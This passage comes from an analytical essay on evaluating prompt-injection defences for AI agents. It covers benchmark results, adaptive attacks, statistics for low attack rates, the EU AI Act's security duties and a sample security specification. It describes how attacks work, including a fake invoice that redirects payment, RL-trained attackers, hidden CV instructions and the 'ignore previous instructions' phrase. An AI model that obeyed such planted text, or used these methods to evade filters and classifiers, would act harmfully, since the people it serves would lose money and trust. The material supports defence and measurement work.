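*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows this task through an agent protected by PIGuard, a small model that looks for planted instructions and deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. PIGuard deleted most of the attacker's message, and the attack failed. But the message had replaced the details of the bill, so the agent could not pay it. Utility under attack can therefore fall even when a defence works, because an attacker who can edit a bill can also remove the information the agent needs.

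The measures are also based on different numbers of runs. The banking application pairs each of its 16 user tasks with each of nine attacker goals, which makes 144 attacked runs. Benign utility depends on only the 16 user tasks, so one task changes it by about six percentage points.

### What filters remove from ordinary work

Filters can make an agent much less useful even when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik's *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an early AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, a loss of about 40% of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

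A detector whose false positive rate per document looks tolerable can still cause a loss this large, because an agent may read several documents for one task. Suppose every task depends on five documents and the detector wrongly discards one needed document in ten. If its mistakes are independent, all five documents survive in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of tasks.

Other defences seem to reduce useful work much less. Some agents store notes, or "memories", from earlier conversations, and an attacker who plants a false memory may influence the agent later. Bhowmik tested four defences against false memories, using five long conversations that contained no attacks. Each defence had three runs of 255 questions.

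Two of the defences never blocked anything. One searched for suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The other was meant to reject messages that did not come from the user, but the dataset treated every message as the user's. A language model that screened incoming messages blocked the same three messages in every run, or 0.4% of the total.

The remaining defence used a language model to vet memories as the agent retrieved them. It dropped 2.2% of memories, but the agent retrieved ten for each question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An auditor looked at 50 of the dropped memories and found a justification in the text for dropping only two.

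The defences did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers. With the vetting defence, accuracy rose by 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. Running all four defences together added 4.5% to the number of tokens. A loss of 2.6 points would be 26 times the error budget of a 99.9% objective, so the results don't rule out a loss that would matter to a strict operator. The study also did not test whether the defences stop attacks, and a defence that never acts would have little effect on accuracy or token use whether or not it could stop one.

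An earlier version of the study reported that the vetting defence reduced utility by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from running the defended and undefended agents on different models. A loss of utility is hard to interpret unless both agents use the same model.

### Attacks that adapt to the filter

AgentDojo's planted messages are fixed, so they have the same weakness as AutoAttack's fixed attacks on image classifiers. Ma and colleagues therefore generate new messages for each defended agent:

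1. They start with known messages and count how often each one succeeds.
2. A language model examines the ranking and suggests why some messages did better.
3. It writes a new message, which the researchers try on the agent and add to the ranking.
4. After six rounds, they keep the most successful new message.

The model that writes the messages sees only the number of successes. It does not know which defence the agent uses.

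An agent based on DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its ordinary tasks (51 of 57) with no filter and 54.4% (31) with PIGuard. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had with no filter. An operator who tested only the fixed attacks would have overestimated the protection gained in exchange for the drop in completed tasks.

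PIGuard did help on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, where it cut the success rate of the generated attacks from 52.4% without a defence to 28.0%. In the tests with fixed attacks, it had again appeared to stop every attack.

This kind of filter has trouble with messages that contain no obvious command. The message generated for the December bill looked like an ordinary invoice with a new account number. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled. A human clerk might well have made the same mistake. Even perfect detection of planted instructions would not help with a document that contains false information but no instructions.

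Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded in 17.3% of runs where the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of runs where the user left the choice of action to a document ("do all the tasks on my to-do list"). The 54.2% comes from only 24 runs based on four user tasks, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the same pattern appeared in two of the three applications in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. This is a problem for anyone reporting a single attack success rate, because people use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out.

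Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a model to write attacks, rewarding it whenever the defended system followed the attack's instructions. One of their targets was Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers had trained to ignore planted instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against it at most 7% of the time on average, while the trained attacker succeeded 87% of the time on its first attempt.

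Yin and colleagues also compared seven other defences on a small model that answered questions from documents. The defences that preserved utility were easy to break, and those that resisted attack also blocked a lot of harmless text. The result is discouraging for filters and for warnings added to the prompt, but the comparison did not include defences that restrict what an agent can do.

Results also depend on how much effort the attacker can spend. Yin and colleagues' attacker, PISmith, succeeded in 62% of AgentDojo cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini. When Ma and colleagues limited every attack to the same small budget, no earlier method, including PISmith, exceeded 23.1% on that model. Ma and colleagues used only three of AgentDojo's applications, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a success rate is hard to interpret without a stated budget.

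### Restricting what untrusted text can influence

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers proposed in 2025, does not try to recognise attacks. It limits what a document can make the agent do, even if the document deceives the model that reads it. For the December bill, it would work roughly like this:

1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the payee and the amount, and makes the payment.
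2. Another language model, which has no tools, reads the bill and extracts those two values.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each action, it checks those origins against a set of security rules.

A command planted in the bill to forward the user's mail would have no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the bill. A false account number could still reach the payment step. But the software would have a record that the number came from an untrusted file, so its rules could block the payment or require the user's approval.

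*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the original results for the CaMeL defence with OpenAI's o3 model. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The threat model excludes documents that only mislead the user, for example through a false summary. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways private information could still leak.

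The seven-point loss is much smaller than the one PIGuard caused, but its size depends on the tasks. CaMeL needs detailed rules for each application, and because it writes its program in advance, the program cannot include actions that the user has left to a document. An earlier evaluation cited by Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDyn but completed none of the users' tasks.

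Asking the user to approve risky actions would recover some of this work, but people are not very good at judging them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but a defence that relies on frequent approval is probably weaker than it looks.

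Progent instead uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules about which tool calls to allow, and ordinary software enforces them. The language model can revise the rules as the agent works, so an attacker can target it. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack that tried to make it permit the harmful action, and tested it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. All the utility figures below come from runs under attack.

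| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Utility with Progent, fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing utility. In email and calendar tasks, it halved utility and had no attacks to stop, since the undefended agent ignored them all. Average utility across the three applications, which fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, does not show this difference. An operator might reasonably use Progent for payments but not for reading a calendar, at least with this model and these attacks.

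The defended agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task. Calls vary in length, so computing may not increase by the same factor, but the extra calls could still make a busy service much slower.

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one on average, but this is only weak evidence that Progent is secure. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They tried only one hand-written design, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on the same principle. Ma and colleagues' generated attacks got past Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

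Their estimates of how much Progent reduces benign utility vary even more. In their AgentDojo tests, the reduction was at most seven points, perhaps because a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules. On AgentDyn, two agents completed fewer than 7% of their tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it. ROPE, which blocks sensitive actions whose details come from untrusted text, performed best across both benchmarks. Several of the researchers who built AutoDojo also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

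In a broader survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that none of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. Some of the defences that control actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. The standard is demanding because "trustworthiness" here includes being able to explain why the defence blocked something.

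### Defences that improve both measures

Some papers report defences that increase useful work and reduce successful attacks. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks that contained planted instructions. The training examples explained why the right action was better than the mistakes the model had made. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 7.59% to 1.26%, and the model's benign utility rose from 27.84% to 37.11%.

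The rise in utility is only nine more tasks out of 97, and some of it may be luck. The training may also have taught a weak model how to use tools. Qwen3-8B, which started with much higher utility, completed nine fewer ordinary tasks after the same kind of training, although its attack success rate fell from 16.97% to 1.05%.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, changed a much smaller part of the model. A language model contains many "attention heads", which determine how strongly the model draws on different parts of the text. The researchers gave each head adjustable gates that can reduce its attention to untrusted text, and trained only those gates. Training reduced most heads' attention to such text. On AgentDojo, the benign utility of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 53.7% to 58.5%, and the attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 0.9%.

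It also did well against a model trained to write attacks. On a separate benchmark, the highest attack success rate was 99% for the undefended model, 82% for a version with a rival defence called SecAlign, and 1% for the version with gates. However, the attacking model's training may have stalled, because an attacker that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. When the researchers gave an attacker full access to another gated model, the attacks needed about three times as much computing to succeed half the time. This is a real improvement, but a determined attacker could obtain that much computing.

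On AgentDyn, however, the same gates cut Llama's benign utility from 33.7% to 18.3%. SecAlign raised utility on both agent benchmarks, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93.7% to 2.0% when the prompt included one worked example. Shilov and colleagues found that the model often answered an example instead of the actual question. Testing on AgentDojo alone would have missed this loss, because SecAlign improved every measure there.

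Gains in utility *under attack* deserve particular caution, because an agent that no longer follows the attacker is more likely to finish the user's task. The same change can therefore improve both the attack and utility scores. With the gates, Llama's utility under attack on AgentDojo rose by 16.2 points, while its benign utility rose by only 4.8. Benign utility is the better measure of how the defence affects users who are not under attack.

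### Adding utility and security together

It is tempting to combine the measures into one score. Wang and colleagues rank their self-reflection models by

composite score = utility under attack + (100 − attack success rate).

The table applies this to their results, with an imaginary agent that does nothing added for comparison.

| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Composite |
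|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.82% | 50.47% | 16.97% | 133.50 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 51.55% | 46.68% | 1.05% | 145.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, banking only | 25.00% | 29.17% | 27.08% | 102.09 |
| Agent that does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100.00 |

The training made Qwen less useful both with and without an attack, yet its composite rose by 12 points. The composite excludes benign utility. An agent that does nothing scores 100, only slightly less than a working but undefended banking agent. The composite also gives one failed task the same weight as one successful attack, much as the ISO's relative IAPAR does with rejected owners and accepted fakes.

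A better comparison uses two numbers that the operator has to estimate. Let *b* be the share of tasks that someone attacks, and let *h* be the harm from a successful attack, measured in completed tasks. The defence is worthwhile if

*b* × *h* × (fall in attack success rate) > (1 − *b*) × (fall in benign utility) + *b* × (fall in utility under attack).

For Qwen, the training lowers the attack success rate by 15.92 points, benign utility by 9.27 and utility under attack by 3.79. If someone attacks one task in 1,000, the training is worthwhile only when the harm from a successful attack outweighs the benefit of about 580 completed tasks. If someone attacks one task in 100, the threshold is about 58. The harm may well exceed both thresholds for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably exceeds neither for one that summarises news articles.

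The composite is the special case in which someone attacks every task and *h* is 1. Few operators would deliberately choose those values, and reporting the three measures separately lets them choose their own.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts means

Attack success rates become harder to interpret as they fall. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Auto mode also scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. The testing company, Trajectory Labs, used 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

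As with fake fingerprints, this does not establish a true rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which FIDO's tests with strangers also rely on. With 720 attempts, the upper limit is 3/720, or 0.42%.

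But ten runs of one scenario provide less evidence than one run each of ten scenarios. The task and the planted text are the same each time, so an agent that resists the attack once will probably resist it again. If repeated runs always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent observations and the limit would be 3/72, or 4.2%. Most cases lie between this and full independence. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of attempts is roughly 720/(1 + 9*ρ*). When *ρ* is 0.5, this is 131 and the limit is 2.3%.

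The attacks were strong enough to succeed sometimes: 5.83% of them worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own coding agent with a comparable review mode. However, Trajectory Labs had tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adaptive attacks on the models tested.

The test also shows little about what auto mode adds, because the Claude models' average attack success rate was only 0.09% with no safeguards beyond the model itself, which left almost no room for improvement. A separate browser test is more informative. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without the extra safeguards and in none of the 129 scenarios with them. By the rule of three, if those scenarios are independent, the upper limit on the success rate with the safeguards is again about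 2.3%.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* later reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had succeeded in three or four of five runs with each version of a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 95%, but even 15% is well above the 4.2% limit from the commissioned test.

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The commissioned test estimates how often an attack from a particular collection succeeds. Rehberger looked for an attack that works and then measured how reliably it works, so his success rate excludes the ideas he discarded.

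Suppose that one in 1,000 possible attacks succeeds 70% of the time and the others always fail. A random set of 72 scenarios would have a 93% chance of containing no working attack, in which case all 720 attempts would fail. The average success rate would be 0.07%, yet anyone who found the right attack would succeed in most attempts. The rule of three therefore limits only the average success rate of attacks like those in the test, not the success rate of the best attack that someone could design.

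Another result from the same announcement lies between these extremes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode's classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An attack that the classifier misses may still fail against the whole agent, but miss rates also rise when the attacker studies the defence.

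Rehberger said that Anthropic had described auto mode to him as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not as a security guarantee. That seems to be as much as a test like this can support. Users also need to know how often the classifier blocks legitimate work. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a blocked action, but does not say how many of the blocks were mistakes.

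### Success after several attempts

Repeated attempts help an attacker here too, as they do against spam filters and phones. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the general formula is

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5's attack success rate as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate within 15 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵ = 3.0%. Rounding could explain only part of the difference, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

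The same gap appears in other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model, and Yin and colleagues report a more extreme case from AgentDojo.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
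| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5-nano, attacked by PISmith | 24% | 10 | 94% | 38% |

The reported rates are lower because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones and keep failing in the hard ones. Opus 5's figures would fit if one scenario in 30 were vulnerable and each attempt on it had a 6% chance of success. The overall rate would then level off at about 3.3%. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally vulnerable, it would reach 18% after 100 attempts. The two published figures aren't enough to tell which forecast is closer, so a developer whose users face persistent attackers should test 100 attempts directly.

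An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. Reports of these figures should therefore include the number of attempts and what the attacker was allowed to change between them.

Comparisons between models are more reliable within one test. The security firm Gray Swan ran the test that produced Opus 5's 2.0%. In that test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 20.0%. Opus 4.5's 63% came from an earlier test that allowed more attempts, so the fall from 63% to 2.0% exaggerates the progress between the two models. These figures date from July 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

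The right number of attack attempts to allow in a test depends on how the agent is used. A phone can lock after a few failed fingerprints, but an agent that reads email has to accept messages from strangers, and one web page can reach thousands of agents. If 10,000 agents each face one attack with a 0.2% chance of success, the average number of successes is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the agents run the same model, successes may cluster, with most planted texts failing on every agent and an occasional one working on a large share of the agents that read it.

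## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to be accurate, robust and secure

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to test their AI systems against attack and which results to publish. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, will limit that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act outlines ethical principles for AI and makes some of them legally binding for high-risk systems.

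A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, border control and law enforcement. Safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, are also high-risk (Annex I). Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to make it accurate, robust and secure. Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers, the organisations that use the system, what level of performance to expect. Unlike Android's rules for fingerprint sensors, neither article sets a numerical limit.

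### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Since attackers keep finding better methods, one security test before launch is unlikely to be enough.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not name cybersecurity, though cybersecurity could count as one of those other metrics.

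Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. This is the closest the article comes to addressing availability, which it never mentions by name. It does not specify whether a broken filter should fail open or closed. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions.

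Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion attacks), confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

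Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general duty presumably covers it, because a stranger who plants instructions in a document is trying to alter the system's outputs. It is less clear whether the duty covers jailbreaks, because the attacker may be an authorised user.

The Act also uses "robustness" differently from most machine-learning researchers. The robust accuracy of an image classifier measures its resistance to deliberate attack, which the Act treats as cybersecurity. Robustness in paragraph 4 mainly concerns accidents, so the promised benchmarks for robustness may not cover attacks.

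Article 15 requires a provider to publish an accuracy figure, but not an attack success rate or any other measure of security. This imbalance is much like the one inside companies.

### What the instructions for use must state

Article 13 closes part of this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the level of accuracy, "including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity", that the provider tested the system against and that deployers can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. A provider that declares accuracy but omits security would therefore break Article 13, even though Article 15 requires only the accuracy declaration.

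But the words "its metrics" most naturally refer to accuracy alone. A provider could arguably describe its cybersecurity level as "high", or name a test that the system passed, without giving a success rate. A deployer would learn little from either unless the provider also described the attacker and the number of attempts. The duty to describe circumstances that affect security may help, because a provider that knows of a successful attack would find it hard to leave it out.

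The instructions must also state, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. This information goes to deployers, and Article 13 does not entitle the people the system is used to assess to see it.

### How standards are meant to fill in the details

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn "appropriate" into something a provider can test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process:

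1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard.
2. Their joint AI committee drafts it, with Commission officials observing.
3. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A system that complies with a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must prove that it breaks the law. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must itself show that its system complies with the law. The contents of a standard therefore matter a great deal.

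The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. To speed up the work, they created a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed standards to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

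By October 2026, one standard had been published. It covers providers' quality management under Article 17, and the Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026, prEN 18282), went out for public enquiry in May 2026. It fills some gaps in Article 15 by defining prompt injection and counting loss of availability as a cybersecurity risk. It also has clauses on red-teaming, on testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks, and on what testers should assume the attacker knows.

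The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough, but these need not be numerical limits. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it has little room for separate limits for border control, hiring and medical devices. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility seems necessary because methods change quickly, but it leaves much of the judgement to the provider.

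The standards for accuracy and robustness are further from completion. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from the German standards institute, shows that the plan in May 2025 was to cover both in one document. They are now separate parts of the framework, and DIN did not open its projects for them until August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so the draft is more likely to explain how to choose and report a metric than to set a minimum accuracy for hiring systems.

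### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The missing standards were one reason for delaying the law itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, also blamed delays in setting up national authorities. Articles 13 and 15 keep their wording but now apply later:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
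| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

For Annex III, this is 16 months later than planned, but the standards may still be late. The quality-management standard took about a year from public enquiry to publication. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear around May 2027, although CEN-CENELEC lists a publication date of 12 January. A draft that enters its enquiry after the end of 2026 would probably not be ready, reviewed and cited by December 2027. Article 15 would still apply, but providers would have to work out for themselves how to show compliance.

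The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A provider might therefore put off redesigning an old system to make it more secure, because the new design would have to meet every other requirement too.

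A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. The amendment's preamble limits this to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, so a declaration that covers only passwords and software updates should not be enough to show that a model resists poisoned training data.

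### A system that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. Hiring is an Annex III use, even if a recruiter approves each recommendation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk.

The provider could already measure most of what the two articles will require. In this invented example, experienced recruiters have judged 2,000 past applications and found 400 of the applicants qualified. The provider runs the software on all 2,000 applications, then alters some of them to test the software's robustness and security.

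| Measurement | Result | Relevant duty |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected | 60 of 400 (15%) | Accuracy |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | Accuracy |
| Qualified applicants with career breaks rejected | 18 of 60 (30%) | Performance for groups |
| Recommendations that change when the CV is a scan | 6 of 200 (3%) | Robustness |
| Rejected CVs that win a recommendation with hidden text copied from the internet | 6 of 300 (2%) | Cybersecurity |
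| The same, with up to 20 versions of the text per CV and the score visible | 75 of 300 (25%) | Cybersecurity |

The software is right about 1,860 of the 2,000 applicants, so the provider could declare an accuracy of 93%. Software that rejected everyone would score 80%, so the two error rates are more useful. The rejection rate for qualified applicants with career breaks has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but it is still well above the 12% rate for other qualified applicants, which an employer would want to know before buying the software.

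The two security results, 2% and 25%, come from the same software. The hidden text is an instruction to recommend the applicant, written in white letters that a recruiter would not see. Most applicants get one attempt and never learn their score, so 2% may be a fair estimate for someone who copies a trick from a website. The 25% is closer to what a paid CV-writing service could achieve with access to the software and time to practise.

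Paragraph 5 also covers attacks other than hidden text. If the software learns from employers' later hiring decisions, the provider should test how many false records it takes to change the recommendations. The provider should also check whether repeated queries can reveal details from the CVs used in training. If it adds a filter for hidden text, it should measure accuracy again with the filter on, because some honest applicants may use templates that contain invisible text.

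### Whether the law should set numbers

The same example shows why a single legal limit would be hard to choose. Among 10,000 similar applicants, the software would recommend 400 unqualified people through ordinary error and reject 7,600. If 1% of those 7,600 hid instructions in their CVs and a quarter of them succeeded, 19 more would get through, which an employer might never notice. If half of the 7,600 hid instructions and the success rate stayed the same, 950 more would get through. A 25% success rate could therefore be tolerable one year and very harmful the next if more applicants tried the attack, even with the same software.

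*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues against uniform criteria for high-risk systems. The systems' techniques and purposes vary so much that criteria both general and useful are "inherently difficult" to derive. It proposes common principles and categories of information instead. The cybersecurity draft adds that defensive techniques are still evolving and are more mature for some types of system than for others. A limit written into law could also remain in force after the attack it was based on is outdated, which would give providers a reason to defend against that attack and neglect newer ones.

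The main argument for numerical limits is that a provider who can choose the test can choose a flattering one. The record of fixed tests for image classifiers and prompt-injection filters gives good reason to worry about this, as does Bunzel's complaint about selective reporting. Meier, for example, wanted NIST to set a binding limit on fakes. Providers do not have to make declarations under the AI Act yet, so none of this is evidence about those declarations. But a lenient standard would make enforcement harder, because the presumption of conformity would require the authorities to prove that a system which passed an easy test was insecure.

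Leaving the numbers to standards also gives a lot of power to the people who write the standards. Questions about transparency and the range of experts on the AI committee were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC maintain that the committee has had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including from small companies, universities and non-profit groups.

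A standard could set a common form for the declaration without setting a limit. Providers would have to state what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets, how often the attacks succeed and how many honest users the defences turn away. This seems the most practical option while attacks are changing so quickly, although it would not keep a very insecure system off the market. Without a common form, an employer offered one screening system with a 2% attack success rate and another with 25% would probably buy the first, even if the only difference was that its provider ran an easier test.

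## A worked specification with accuracy, availability and security targets

A company can write a declaration of this kind for its own AI agent without waiting for a law or a standard. Numerical targets currently tend not to cover security. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives numerical targets for an agent's everyday work, such as completing over 85% of tasks, producing a first useful output within five seconds and passing fewer than 15% of tasks to a human. Its security checklist lists six threats with mitigations for each, but gives no numbers for judging whether the mitigations work.

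An online shop runs a customer-service agent that answers questions, changes orders and pays refunds of up to $200 without asking a human. The agent receives a million requests a month, of which 40,000 are for refunds. The shop and all figures about it, including targets, costs and error rates, are invented. Figures from real studies appear with their sources.

### From "must be secure" to a testable statement

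Suppose the shop's first draft says that the agent "must be secure against prompt injection". No test could show that the agent meets this requirement, and a single hijacked refund in ten years would violate it. *Security and Privacy* recommends stating security requirements explicitly, for example that hidden text in an image must not trick a moderation system into deleting user accounts. It also warns that developers cannot ensure many security properties in the model alone, and that some may be unrealistic. The shop therefore has to decide how much failure it will accept, and against which attackers.

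| Part | The shop's requirement (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|
| Asset | Money paid out as refunds |
| Attacker | Anyone who can put text in a product listing, delivery note or attachment that the agent reads, and who knows which model and filter the shop uses |
| Attempts allowed | Up to 20 per campaign, each adapted to the agent's last reply |
| Test set and holder | 300 independent campaigns, designed and kept by an outside testing company |
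| Success | The payment ledger shows a refund that the order record does not justify |
| Statistic | Share of campaigns that succeed, with its upper 95% confidence limit |
| Threshold | Upper limit below 1% |
| Retest | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the model, filter or tools change |
| Action on failure | A human approves every refund until the agent passes a new test |

The customer who sends the attachment may also be the attacker. The requirement covers that case too, because the shop loses the same money.

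Several of these parts would suit any security measure. Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024), in *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (NIST's SP 800-55), suggest recording a measure's scope, formula, target, dates and responsible people. Their list has no field for an attacker, so the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities come from the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2). The action on failure resembles Android's classes in that a system with a poor result loses a privilege.

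Earlier methods for assessing security risk in machine learning relied more on expert judgement. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) also starts from assets, attackers and capabilities, but then relies on security experts to help rank the attacks by severity. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) combines weighted ratings into scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Such scores can help a company decide what to test first, but the shop can't tell from a score of 3 out of 5 whether attackers succeed one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

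The definition of a successful attack needs the most care. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) counts an injection as successful if it makes the agent select an unsafe action, such as an irreversible one. The shop instead checks whether money moved, because a filter's log can be misleading. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) judged attacks on a coding agent by the files and messages that arrived, since a log can record a block even though the data got through by another route. Even so, their automatic checker missed three leaks in one set of 72 runs. The shop should therefore have a person review some of the campaigns that the ledger check counts as failed attacks.

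### One table for all the targets

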